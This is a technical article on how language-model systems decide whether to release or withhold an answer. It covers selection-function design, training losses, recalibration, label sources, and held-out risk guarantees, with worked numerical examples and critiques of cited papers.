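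Althoubi found that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A selection function fitted in one mode could therefore give this signal a weight with the wrong sign for the other mode. A learned combination of six signals also brought no improvement outside the domain of its training problems.

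### The region each form can release

With two scores, each answer is a point on a plane, and a selection function releases the answers that fall in a certain region. If the true-or-false judgement is on the horizontal axis and agreement is on the vertical axis, a cut-off on one score releases everything to one side of a vertical or horizontal line. A cut-off on each score releases a rectangle in the top right corner, so an answer must pass both. A weighted sum has a sloping line as its boundary, which lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on the other. A trained network can have a curved boundary or release several separate regions.

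Suppose each score has three levels, all nine combinations are equally common, and these are the shares of right answers:

| | Low judgement | Middle judgement | High judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Middle agreement | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| Low agreement | 20% | 50% | 85% |

The target selective risk is 10%, and the operator releases or withholds each group as a whole. The first column of results below is for this grid, and the second is for a version in which the middle group is right only 60% of the time.

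| Form | Best coverage, original grid | Best coverage, weak middle |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 33% | 33% |
| A cut-off on each score, both required | 44% | 33% |
| Weighted sum | 67% | 44% |
| Any region | 67% | 56% |

In the original grid, a weighted sum releases the six best groups, and a network cannot improve on that. In the grid with the weak middle, the best region includes the top left and bottom right corners but not the centre. No straight line can put both corners on one side and the centre on the other, because the centre is halfway between them. A network could learn this region, but a rule that releases an answer when either score is high would also work, if someone thought to try it.

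More flexible forms need more labels. If a single cut-off has a true selective risk of 10%, an estimate of that risk from 100 released answers has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and 900 answers reduce it to 1 point. Two cut-offs with 20 possible positions each make 400 pairs, and on a small sample the best-scoring pair will score well partly by chance. For a weighted sum, a rough rule is at least ten examples of the rarer outcome per weight. With five signals and a 10% error rate, that means about 500 labelled answers.

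The number of labels a network needs is harder to estimate. A network with two inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 16 units would have 1,249 parameters, and hidden layers of that size overfitted in one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' cascade experiments. Regularisation and early stopping reduce the number of labels needed, but nobody can calculate that number from the parameter count. A network can also be as large as the language model itself, like the fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-14B that Terven and colleagues used.

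A weighted sum or a network usually combines the input scores into one score with a single cut-off. The operator can later change coverage by moving that cut-off, without refitting the weighted sum or network. If each input score has a separate cut-off instead, many combinations of cut-offs could lower coverage by ten points, and choosing among them requires labelled data again.

### Deciding before, during or after the answer

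A selection function that decides before the model answers can use only the question and the model's internal state after processing it, but abstaining at that point takes very little computation. If the function decides after the model answers, it can use every signal, but the system has already done the computation to generate the answer. This extra computation matters most for reasoning models, which may generate thousands of tokens before they reach an answer.

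Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. Each model first attempted every training problem five times. A maths problem was labelled solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because guessing succeeds more often on those. The model then learned to write a short rationale and then a decision, with a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise.

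They compared methods by macro F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the two decisions. For Qwen3-4B on maths, the results were:

| Basis for the decision | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Question only, best untrained method | 0.57 |
| Lowest token probability in one answer | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.75 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 |
| Question only, after reinforcement learning | 0.80 |

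The trained decision slightly outperformed agreement without generating a full solution, using about 151 tokens per question. A probe on the question, which leaves the model unchanged, did worse. In a separate comparison averaged over three runs, the probe scored 0.71 and reinforcement learning scored 0.85.

This training changes the model that solves the problems, so it could also make the model worse at solving them. After fine-tuning on the bare labels, the models kept only a third of their original maths performance on average, while reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it. Across eight maths and coding settings, 4.5% of the solvability labels changed after training, less than the 5.4% that Yang and colleagues expected from random sampling alone.

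The maths labels are not quite right for a selection function, though, because they mark a problem as solvable if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the problem will usually be labelled solvable even though a single answer is probably wrong. An operator who shows users one answer should train on whether a single answer is correct.

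Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let the system stop partway through a solution. At every token, a small network uses the model's hidden activations to estimate V, the probability that the final answer will be correct given the question and everything generated so far. The system abstains as soon as V falls below r, the value of abstaining on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. To train the network, they labelled every position in a solution according to whether its final answer was correct. One correctness label supplies hundreds of training examples, although they are far from independent.

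On OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems, they compared this with deciding from the question alone and deciding after 100 tokens. The table shows the accuracy of released answers at 10% coverage for the best method of each kind.

| Model | No abstention | From the question | After 100 tokens | At any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

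Letting the system stop at any token is more accurate than using a probe on the question, but it saves less computation. Across both models and two datasets, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as the probe when the system abstained on a tenth of the problems, and 92–95% as many when it abstained on nine tenths.

None of these baselines scores the finished solution. A finished solution includes all its earlier parts, so an ideal score computed at the end would select at least as well as any rule that stops early. The advantage of stopping early is that it saves tokens.

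The stopping rule can also abstain too early. Suppose r is 0.40 and V is now 0.35, but the next step will reveal either a promising approach with V = 0.70 or a dead end with V = 0, each with probability one half. Under the rule, the model abstains, which yields 0.40. Waiting one step and abstaining only at the dead end has an expected value of ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.55. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when the underlying model already generates the best possible continuation, which real models do not.

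### Training both parts together

Designers can also train the predictor and the selection function together, as Cortes and colleagues did. With a neural network, the hope is that it will concentrate on the cases it is going to answer. The best-known example comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*. Their image classifier has a shared body and three outputs, or heads:

- The prediction head gives the class.
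- The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the system releases the prediction if g is high enough.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training.

The designer chooses a target coverage c, and training minimises

½ × [selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ × auxiliary loss.

Here selective risk is the average prediction loss weighted by g, and coverage is the average of g. The squared term penalises the network when coverage falls below the target. With a target of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.60, it adds 32 × 0.15² = 0.72. Without the auxiliary head, the network could settle on a subset of images that look easy before it had learned useful visual features, and then overfit to that subset. The auxiliary loss counts every image equally, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them.

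The penalty only holds coverage near the target. On CIFAR-10, a target of 75% produced 80% coverage on test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by adjusting the cut-off on g until the network answers the target share of a separate set of images. These images need no labels, and with 5,000 of them, coverage is within about 2 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence. After this correction, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its highest class probability.

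That comparison changes two things at once, the classifier and the selection rule. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated them. They trained SelectiveNet as usual, then ignored its selection head and ranked the same predictions by the prediction head's highest class probability. On ImageNet-100, a photograph collection with 100 classes, the selective risks were:

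| Coverage | Selection head | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.44% | 7.89% |
| 80% | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| 70% | 3.38% | 2.21% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| 20% | 48.87% | 47.10% |

The plain score did better at all these coverages, and also for two other methods, including self-adaptive training, that add an "abstain" output to the classifier. Feng and colleagues conclude that joint training helped by producing a better classifier, and that the selection head, with its own parameters to learn, was another thing that could go wrong. The collapse at 20% coverage affects both columns, so it has a different cause. Feng and colleagues suspect that a network with such a low coverage target can set g near zero for most images and largely stop learning from them.

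This result applies only partly to a scorer trained afterwards on a fixed language model. Designers can train such a scorer on new questions, where the model makes its usual share of errors. A selection head instead learns from the classifier's own training images, which the classifier may fit so well that few errors remain. The plain score is also a weaker baseline for free-text answers, because wording and length affect it. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the same dataset beat answer probability in all sixteen comparisons of model, dataset and type of error.

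*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023) also provides direct evidence from text generation. It describes a selection function for a model that rewrites sentences so that they make sense out of context. Using 2,000 hand-labelled rewrites, the function improved coverage by 10–25% over the baselines at various levels of precision. Feng and colleagues' test is still worth repeating for every learned selection function, because it is the simplest way to find out whether the added function contributes to the improvement.

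### Can separate training find the right rule?

Giving the classifier and the selection function separate outputs and training them together faces a theoretical objection. Nobody can efficiently minimise the true cost of errors and abstentions, so training uses a smoother substitute loss. This loss should at least be consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough network leads to Chow's rule. Cortes and colleagues had achieved this for two classes. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) showed why it is much harder with more than two.

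Chow's rule depends only on the highest class probability. With two classes, a highest probability of 0.80 means the other is 0.20. With three, the rest could be 0.20 and 0, or 0.10 and 0.10. Chow's rule treats these cases alike, but a typical substitute loss does not, so it can put the boundary for abstaining in different places. For one natural exponential loss with K classes and abstention cost c, the ratio of two scaling constants would have to equal both

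(K − 2) + 2√((K − 1)(1 − c)/c) and 2√((1 − c)/c).

With two classes and c = 0.2, both expressions equal 4. With ten classes, the first is 20 and the second is still 4, so no choice of constants works. Ni and colleagues did not determine whether some other loss might work. They recommended training an ordinary classifier and applying a threshold to its estimated probability.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) answered the open question in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*. They proved that a broad family of losses fails unless the smallest achievable classification loss depends only on the highest class probability, and they found three losses that meet this condition. One is the mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its smallest expected value is 1 minus the highest class probability, as required, but it is hard to optimise in practice.

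Their other solution is to train the classifier first, fix it, and then fit the selection function r(x) to its errors. For each example the loss is

[1 if the prediction is wrong, otherwise 0] × Φ(−r) + c × Φ(r),

where Φ is a decreasing function such as log(1 + e^(−r)). The first term pushes r down on errors and the second pushes it up everywhere. If the prediction is right with probability p, the expected loss is smallest at r = log(c/(1 − p)). This is positive exactly when p > 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. The number of classes no longer matters because the only question left is whether the prediction is right, so the same argument works for a language model with an unlimited range of answers.

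In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the two-stage method also did best. Its average loss from errors and abstentions on CIFAR-100 was 9.23%, compared with 14.99% for joint training with the mean absolute error and 10.40% for the better of two existing methods. They did not test a plain confidence threshold, citing earlier work where it did worse than those existing methods. The theory supports fitting a selection function to a fixed model, but these experiments do not show how much this improves on a well-chosen threshold.

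### The baseline to beat

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a model may need a better confidence score than the default, the highest class probability. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, tested simple repairs on 84 pretrained image classifiers. The most successful repair divides a classifier's logits by their p-norm, (|z₁|^p + |z₂|^p + …)^(1/p), which measures their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a highest class probability of 0.67, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87. After the division the two sets are identical, so only the relative sizes of the logits affect the score.

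The only parameter to fit is p. Cattelan and Silva chose it to minimize the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier with an unusually poor confidence score, the rescaled area fell from 0.44 to 0.17. Such changes to the confidence score helped 58 of the 84 classifiers considerably. For the others, the operator can keep the original score. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p almost optimally on ImageNet, even though it has 1,000 classes.

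The formula applies directly to multiple-choice questions, where each option has a logit, but not to free text, where each token has its own set of logits. The equivalent for free text is to try a few easily computed summaries of the token probabilities, such as the average logarithm or the minimum, and keep the one that ranks best on a few hundred labelled answers. In Yang and colleagues' maths test, the minimum, without any training, came within 0.04 of the model trained by reinforcement learning.

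## Training the selection function and recalibrating its output

Once a designer has chosen the inputs and form of a selection function, fitting it takes five steps:

1. Run the fixed model on a sample of the questions it will face in use, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Divide the questions into four parts, for training, recalibration, certification and testing.
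4. Fit the selection function to the training part.
5. Fit a map from its raw output to a calibrated probability, using the recalibration part.

The trivia experiment by Terven and colleagues followed this order. They ran Qwen3-14B on 2,000 training questions and kept four answers to each, one generated by always taking the most probable token and three sampled at random. That made 8,000 labelled examples. They then trained a small set of extra weights to raise the logit of "True" relative to "False" on right answers and to lower it on wrong ones. They used another 500 questions for development, 500 for recalibration and 2,000 for testing. They set none aside for certification because they were not aiming for a risk guarantee. Training the function three times took less than two hours on one machine.

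On the test questions, the learned function had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the model's original true-or-false score. To check whether the extra labels alone could explain the gain, the researchers used the same 8,000 labels to fit a logistic regression on the original score. Under the paper's scoring rule, the regression averaged 0.0241, compared with 0.0242 for the recalibrated threshold without those labels and 0.0425 for the learned function, so the labels helped only when the function took the question and answer as input.

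### What leaks between the parts

The data has to be split by question, so that all four answers to a question are in the same part. If two were in the training part and two in the test part, the function could do well on the test by memorizing the question. Near-duplicate questions cause the same problem, and Terven and colleagues excluded test questions whose text matched one they had already used.

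Recalibrating the selection function on the same data used to train it makes the function look too reliable. Suppose the function has partly memorised its training data, so that answers it scores at 0.95 are right 99% of the time on that data but only 85% of the time on new questions. A recalibration map fitted to the training answers would raise 0.95 to 0.99, when the correct score for new questions is 0.85.

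Certification and test data no longer give a fair measure of a selection function's risk if they were used to choose it. Suppose a designer compares 20 versions that all have a true selective risk of 10%, each on a separate set of 100 released answers. The lowest error rate among them will be about 5% on average. If all the versions were tested on the same set, their results would be correlated and the bias would be smaller, but the best version's error rate would still tend to understate its true risk. Terven and colleagues therefore kept the final version from every training run and did not use test results to choose anything.

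Recalibration and certification can sometimes safely use the same data. A recalibration map that never decreases does not reorder the answers, so a bound that holds for every cut-off on the raw score also holds for every cut-off on the recalibrated score. A map that also uses the topic or another signal can reorder the answers, so fitting it requires data separate from the certification data.

### Why labels expire

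Christopher Mohri and colleagues note in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* that hand-made labels are specific to one predictor, because a new version of the model gives different answers. Changing the prompt, sampling temperature or document index can also change the answers.

Old pairs of questions and answers can still be useful for training a function that reads only text, because the old labels remain true of the old answers. But the pairs are no longer a fair sample of what the system produces, which matters more for recalibration and certification. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its successor 85%, while the distributions of scores for right answers and for wrong answers stay the same. A score that used to mean an 80% chance of being right now means 91%, because the odds have risen from 4 to 1 to almost 10 to 1. An operator who kept the old map from scores to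 probabilities would withhold answers that should be released. If the successor were less accurate instead, the operator would release too many answers.

Keeping only the labels for questions where the new model repeats the old answer does not solve this. The model is stable on those questions, so its accuracy on them is probably not typical.

After each model update, relabelling takes little more than rerunning the model if there are reference answers and an automatic matcher, but a team that relies on human labels has to pay for them again.

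### Where the labels come from

| Source | Cost | Typical mistake | What the function may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching against reference answers | Almost none | Rejects right answers in unexpected wording | To distrust long or unusual answers |
| Entailment model | One pass through a model | Accepts answers that include the reference and add something false | To trust long answers that cover several possibilities |
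| Language model as judge | One or more calls to a large model | Accepts a misconception it shares with the answering model | To trust shared misconceptions |
| Human review | Up to several minutes of a person's time | Treats borderline cases inconsistently | The reviewers' policy on borderline cases |

Exact matching errs mostly by marking right answers wrong. The human review by Terven and colleagues found only mistakes of this kind, and it confirmed all 64 answers that the matching had marked right. A function trained on such labels estimates the probability that an answer is both right and worded like the reference. If the matcher accepted the same share of right answers of every kind, the function would only be too cautious. But suppose short answers are right 80% of the time and the matcher accepts 95% of the right ones, while long answers are right 90% of the time and it accepts 70%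 of the right ones. The labels then mark 76% of short answers and 63% of long ones as right, which reverses their order, and recalibrating on the same kind of label can't correct that.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this kind of bias in common automatic labels. They compared seven ways of marking answers with the judgements of four human annotators on each of 450 answers. Measures of word overlap often agreed poorly with people, and a popular one, ROUGE-L, favoured short answers. A language-model judge and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best. The length of the answer looked like a competitive confidence score when word overlap supplied the labels, but it came last when the language-model judge supplied them. They were testing confidence scores, but a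 selection function trained on the overlap labels would presumably also overrate length as a sign of correctness.

Random labelling errors do less damage because they preserve the order of answers from least to most likely to be right. If a judge flips one label in 20 at random, an answer that is 98% likely to be right gets the label "right" 93% of the time. But the errors also compress the scale. No answer can look more than 95% likely to be right, so an operator who wanted 96% would release no answers.

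Random errors also make a good score look worse in tests. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive that if each label flips with probability e, an AUC of A becomes

A(1 − 2e) + e.

When right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping 10% of the labels lowers an AUC of 0.85 to 0.78. If 90% of the answers are right, the same noise lowers it to 0.67, because half the answers labelled wrong are actually right.

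A language-model judge may label the same answer differently when it is rerun or given a different prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges and prompts, and found that using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of their performance estimates. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and to produce the confidence score, since its mistakes in the two roles would tend to agree. A judge also needs testing before use. Terven and colleagues rejected a local judge after it gave the expected verdict on only 44 of 56 difficult cases.

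Human review has its own problem, because people must decide what counts as right. In 761 of the 2,000 sentence rewrites that Mohri and colleagues labelled, the model had added a detail that appeared only in the Wikipedia page's title, such as expanding "Taylor" to "Goldie Taylor". The researchers counted these rewrites as right because such additions are usually true on Wikipedia, and 89% of the sample was labelled right. If they had counted them as wrong, the figure would have been 51%.

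A reasonable compromise is to use automatic labels for the large training part and human labels for the recalibration and certification parts, which can be smaller. The human labels correct the scale of the function's output and keep the measured error rate accurate. Any wrong ordering the function learned from the automatic labels remains and reduces coverage.

### Two losses

Developers usually train the selection function with cross-entropy loss. If its output is q, the loss is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average loss is smallest at q = p, so the function learns to estimate p. The operator chooses the confidence threshold after training.

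Mohri and colleagues build the cut-off into training instead. Their function gives each answer a number r, and the system releases the answer if r is above zero. The true loss is 1 for releasing a wrong answer and c for abstaining.

Training minimises a smooth substitute that is never smaller than this cost. Let y be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let a and b be positive constants. The system pays the cost of 1 when y = −1 and r is positive. In that case r − y is positive, so exp(a(r − y)/2) is more than 1. The system pays c when r is zero or negative, and then exp(−br) is at least 1. Since exponentials are always positive, the sum

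exp(a(r − y)/2) + c exp(−br)

is always at least as large as the true cost.

This loss leads to the right decisions only if a, b and c fit together. For an answer with correctness probability p, the average loss is

A(p) exp(ar/2) + c exp(−br), where A(p) = p e^(−a/2) + (1 − p) e^(a/2).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

exp((a/2 + b)r) = 2bc / (a A(p)).

The best r is therefore positive exactly when A(p) is less than 2bc/a. Since A(p) falls as p rises, this happens above a single value of p. Chow's rule requires that value to be 1 − c, so the condition is

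2bc/a = c e^(a/2) + (1 − c) e^(−a/2).

With c = 0.05 and a = 2, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 2.718 + 0.95 × 0.368 = 0.485, and b is 0.485 × 2/(2 × 0.05), or about 9.7. If b is too low, at 5, the best r is negative even for an answer that is certainly right, so the system never answers. At b = 20, which is too high, the system releases every answer with p above 0.73.

With b = 9.7, the best r is 0.020 for p = 0.99, zero for p = 0.95, −0.020 for p = 0.90 and −0.108 for p = 0.50. The best r rises with p, so a perfectly trained r ranks answers in the same order as p. With unlimited labels, a flexible enough function trained with cross-entropy and given a cut-off of 0.95 would release the same answers.

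### What the consistency bound promises

Mohri and colleagues prove a bound that connects the smooth loss to the true cost. Let E be the amount by which a fitted function's average smooth loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The function's average true cost then exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most K√E, where

K = 2/(e^(a/2) − e^(−a/2)) × √((c + I)I/c)

and I is the right-hand side of the condition above. For c = 0.05 and a = 2, K is 1.94. Training that brings the smooth loss to its minimum therefore also leads to the best decisions.

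The constant K is slightly too small, however. Suppose every answer is wrong and the function gives them all an r just above zero. The system's loss is then 1 per question when it could be 0.05, an excess of 0.95. E is 0.216, so the bound allows an excess of only 0.90. The proof applies an inequality to numbers above 1, but the paper establishes it only for numbers between 0 and 1. Raising K to about 2.05 fixes the bound for these values of a and c without changing the square root.

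Even with the right constant, the bound is weak when training is only moderately good. Always abstaining gives a loss of 0.05, and the bound can show that a function does better only when E is below about 0.0006. The bound also does not give the number of labels needed to reach a given E, and for a restricted family of functions it includes extra terms that nobody can estimate.

Training with a given c also does not guarantee that the fitted function's selective risk will be at most c. In the experiment on sentence rewrites, training with c = 0.04 gave an average selective risk of 0.047.

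### The sentence-rewriting experiment

Mohri and colleagues used a large language model as the selection function, which read the original passage and the rewrite. They trained it on 1,500 of their labelled rewrites and tested it on the other 500, repeating this four times with different splits. They trained one version with each loss and compared both with a threshold on the probability the rewriting model gave its own output. In their main result, the error rate fell from 11.0% to 5.1% at 90.6% coverage. The table in the 2024 conference version instead gives 5.5% at that coverage and 5.1% at 88.1%.

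| Method | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss, c = 0.07 | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| Surrogate loss, c = 0.05 | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.1% | 64.4% |
| Threshold on output probability | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Perfect ordering | 5.0% | 93.6% |

The last row shows the limit for any selection function. The surrogate loss comes close to it here but not at stricter targets. At a selective risk of 1.7%, its coverage was 44.8%, while the limit was about 91%. Cross-entropy reached 29.8% coverage at a risk of 1.9%.

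The two losses have the same ideal solution, so the gap of more than 20 points at 5.1% may come partly from how the experiment read the cross-entropy model's output. It ranked rewrites by the raw logit of "yes", whereas the surrogate version used the softmax probability of "yes". Cross-entropy training controls the differences between logits, not their absolute level. If the logits for "yes" and "no" are 4 and 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.95, and if they are 6 and 5, it is 0.73. The raw "yes" logit still ranks the second case higher. Terven and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy but used the difference between the two logits, which avoids the problem.

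The cut-offs were also noisier for cross-entropy. Each came from half of the test rewrites, about 250, of which only about 27 were wrong. Across the four splits, coverage had a standard deviation of 10 points for cross-entropy and 1 point for the surrogate loss at c = 0.07. This noise helps explain why the cross-entropy results were unstable, but it is a weaker explanation for their low average.

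Third, training with the surrogate loss may really produce a better order from limited data. Each training set held only about 165 wrong rewrites. At r = 0, a wrong answer pushes r down (1 − c)/c times as hard as a right answer pushes it up, which is 19 times for c = 0.05, so errors have a strong influence from the start. Cross-entropy weights right and wrong answers equally when q is 0.5 and reaches the ratio of 19 only when q is 0.95. Mohri and colleagues also trained a separate model for each value of c, while a single cross-entropy model was used for every target.

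They also tested a weighted version of cross-entropy on two sets of small images, where the surrogate loss still generally did better, but by smaller margins than on the rewrites. They did not test cross-entropy on the rewrites with the probability of "yes" as the score, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from the loss itself. If an operator expects to change the cut-off, cross-entropy with that score is still the natural first choice. The surrogate loss is worth trying when the penalty for abstaining is fixed and errors are scarce.

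### Logistic and isotonic recalibration

Cross-entropy aims at calibrated probabilities, but a flexible function trained on limited data often becomes overconfident. Logistic recalibration corrects this with two parameters. If z is the function's logit, the new probability is

1/(1 + exp(−(αz + β))),

where α stretches or compresses the scale and β shifts it. A raw probability of 0.95 corresponds to z = 2.94. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.4, it becomes 0.75. The designer chooses α and β to minimise cross-entropy on the recalibration part.

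Terven and colleagues recalibrated this way and measured the result with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

| Score | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true-or-false judgement | 0.314 | 0.189 |
| Learned selection function | 0.161 | 0.154 |

The learned function needed little correction. Its Brier score before recalibration was better than the original judgement's score after recalibration, because recalibration left the original judgement's ranking unchanged.

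Isotonic recalibration finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels, without assuming a particular curve. It does this by merging neighbouring answers whenever a higher score has a lower accuracy. Suppose eight answers, ordered from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong and right. The method assigns a probability of 0 to the first answer, 1/3 to each of the next three, 2/3 to each of the three after that, and 1 to the last.

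The last answer gets a probability of 1 from a single label. This is a poor basis for a strict cut-off, so isotonic recalibration needs more labels than logistic recalibration, especially at the top of the scale. Using the raw score to break ties, such as those in the two groups of three, keeps the original order.

Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value, and against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the classes separately. They cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which all three consistently lowered the AUC.

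A recalibration map also depends on the questions used to fit it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted a temperature for a model that chooses among listed options. This reduced the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033 on synthetic data similar to the fitting data. On public datasets, the same temperature made the probabilities worse, raising the cross-entropy from 0.123 to 0.232 in a task with four possible intents.

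### Calibration among the released answers

A score can be calibrated over all questions and still be miscalibrated on the answers that users see. In the example with questions about people and about quantities, the calibrated score for a high-confidence answer is 82.5%. A selection function that also uses the topic may release the answers about people and withhold those about quantities. Users then see a score of 82.5% on high-confidence answers that are right 95% of the time, and 65% on low-confidence answers that are right 90% of the time.

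The displayed score can also be too high. If a business rule released only the questions about quantities, the high-confidence answers would still show 82.5%, but only 70% would be right. In both cases the selection uses information that the displayed score leaves out, so the released answers with a given score are no longer typical of all answers with that score. This error matters when users read the score or another program relies on it, but it does not affect selective risk, which depends only on which answers the system releases.

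The remedy is to recalibrate the score used for selection and display the result. Suppose the system computes a combined score from topic and confidence, and releases every answer that scores at least 0.85. It then releases all the answers that score 0.90, so if 90% of them were right before selection, 90% are right after it.

If the operator must display the original score, they can instead recalibrate it on released answers only. At 50% coverage, this leaves about 250 of 500 labelled answers, and the operator has to refit the map whenever the selection rule changes. The map also gives only an average for each score. If the operator in the example also releases a quarter of the high-confidence answers about quantities, 90% of the released high-confidence answers are right overall, but 95% of those about people are right and 70% of those about quantities.

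### A pipeline from signals to refusal

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) combines these steps in a system called UniCR. It collects between 8 and 32 signals for each answer, including token probabilities, agreement among up to five samples, support from retrieved passages, and the results of tools such as unit tests for code. A logistic regression or a small neural network turns these signals into a probability that the answer is correct. The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for calibration error. UniCR then sets the cut-off using separate labelled data, a fifth of the development set.

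The UniCR paper reports a calibration error 18–35% lower than that of temperature scaling on token scores. Removing the agreement signals reduced coverage by 2–4 points at a 5% error target, and the neural network sometimes overfitted small samples where logistic regression did not. These results are hard to check, because the paper gives them as ranges, does not name the language models and leaves its references to the full tables blank.

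UniCR has two ways to set the cut-off. One takes the highest coverage at which the selective risk measured on the separate data meets the target. That is reasonable in practice, but the measured risk may be low by luck. The other is supposed to give a guarantee, and sets the cut-off at

1 − the (1 − α) quantile of (1 − score) among the wrong answers.

This formula has a serious error. With α = 0.05, it sets the cut-off so that only 5% of wrong answers score below it, and the system releases the other 95% or so. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the system releases about 380 of the 400 wrong ones. Even if it also releases all 600 right answers, the selective risk is 39%.

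Reversing the quantile would release only 5% of the wrong answers, but it still would not control selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. That share also depends on how many right answers the system releases. The 20 wrong answers released would be 3% of all released answers if the system also releases all 600 right ones, and 17% if it releases only 100 of them.

Oehri and colleagues also claim that the guarantee holds when the questions change, but this contradicts their own method section. It requires exchangeability, which means that new questions must be like a random draw from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose the system releases 500 of 1,000 answers and 25 of those are wrong, for a selective risk of 5%. On a new topic, the scores might be exactly the same while a widespread misconception makes 100 of the 500 wrong. A fixed cut-off would release the same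 number of answers at a selective risk of 20%. Oehri and colleagues report that UniCR met its risk target in tests on held-out topics and time periods, but these tests can show at most that it worked under those particular changes.

Recalibration can fail when a model is used on a different dataset, as an experiment by Terven and colleagues shows. They recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the same map and cut-offs to NQ-Open. If the scores had stayed calibrated, a cut-off of 0.65 would have kept selective risk below 35%. On TriviaQA, selective risk at this cut-off was 16.2% for the learned function and 23.0% for the model's own recalibrated score. On NQ-Open, it rose to 45.7% and 63.2%. Exact matching inflates all four figures, and it is still unclear by how much after a partial human review.

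## Bounding the error rate with a held-out sample

A risk guarantee requires labelled answers that were not used to build the selection function. The designer first freezes the language model, its prompt and settings, and the selection function. The operator then runs the system on the certification sample, a random sample of the questions it will receive, and labels the answers. The operator uses these labels only to choose the final cut-off on the function's output.

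Freezing the selection function simplifies the problem because even a large neural network then only assigns a number to each answer. For any cut-off fixed in advance, each released answer in the sample has the same chance of being wrong, the true selective risk, independently of the others. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. This is true however the designer trained the function, and whether or not its scores are calibrated. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) prove guarantees of this kind for any model and any distribution of data.

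A bad score reduces coverage but does not invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of questions and its score is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Selective risk is 30% at every cut-off, so if the target is 10%, almost always no cut-off will pass and the system will abstain on every question.

Certifying a frozen learned function takes no more labels than certifying a threshold on the model's own confidence, but training the function takes additional labels that the operator cannot reuse for certification. With 2,000 labelled answers, an operator could use all of them to certify a plain threshold, or use 1,000 to train a function and 1,000 to certify it. Training a function is better only if its improved ranking adds more coverage than the operator loses by certifying with the smaller sample.

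### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers on this subject prove three different things, often in similar words.

- A high-probability guarantee covers the cut-off that the operator will actually use. At a confidence level of 95%, at least 95% of the certification samples the operator might have drawn lead to a cut-off with a selective risk within the target.
- An average guarantee covers many imagined repetitions, each with a new certification sample and a new question. Of all the answers released across these repetitions, the share that are wrong is within the target.
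- A per-question bound limits the share of all questions that get a wrong released answer. Questions on which the system abstains count in the total.

Suppose the target selective risk is 5%, and half of the possible certification samples lead to a risk of 2% and the other half to 8%, with the same coverage. A guarantee on the average risk holds, but an operator has only one sample, and half the time the risk will be 8%. A high-probability guarantee can hold even when the average risk exceeds the target. If 95% of samples lead to a risk of exactly 5% and the rest to 40%, the guarantee holds at 95% confidence, but the average risk is 6.75%. For someone who will deploy one system with one cut-off, the high-probability guarantee is usually more useful.

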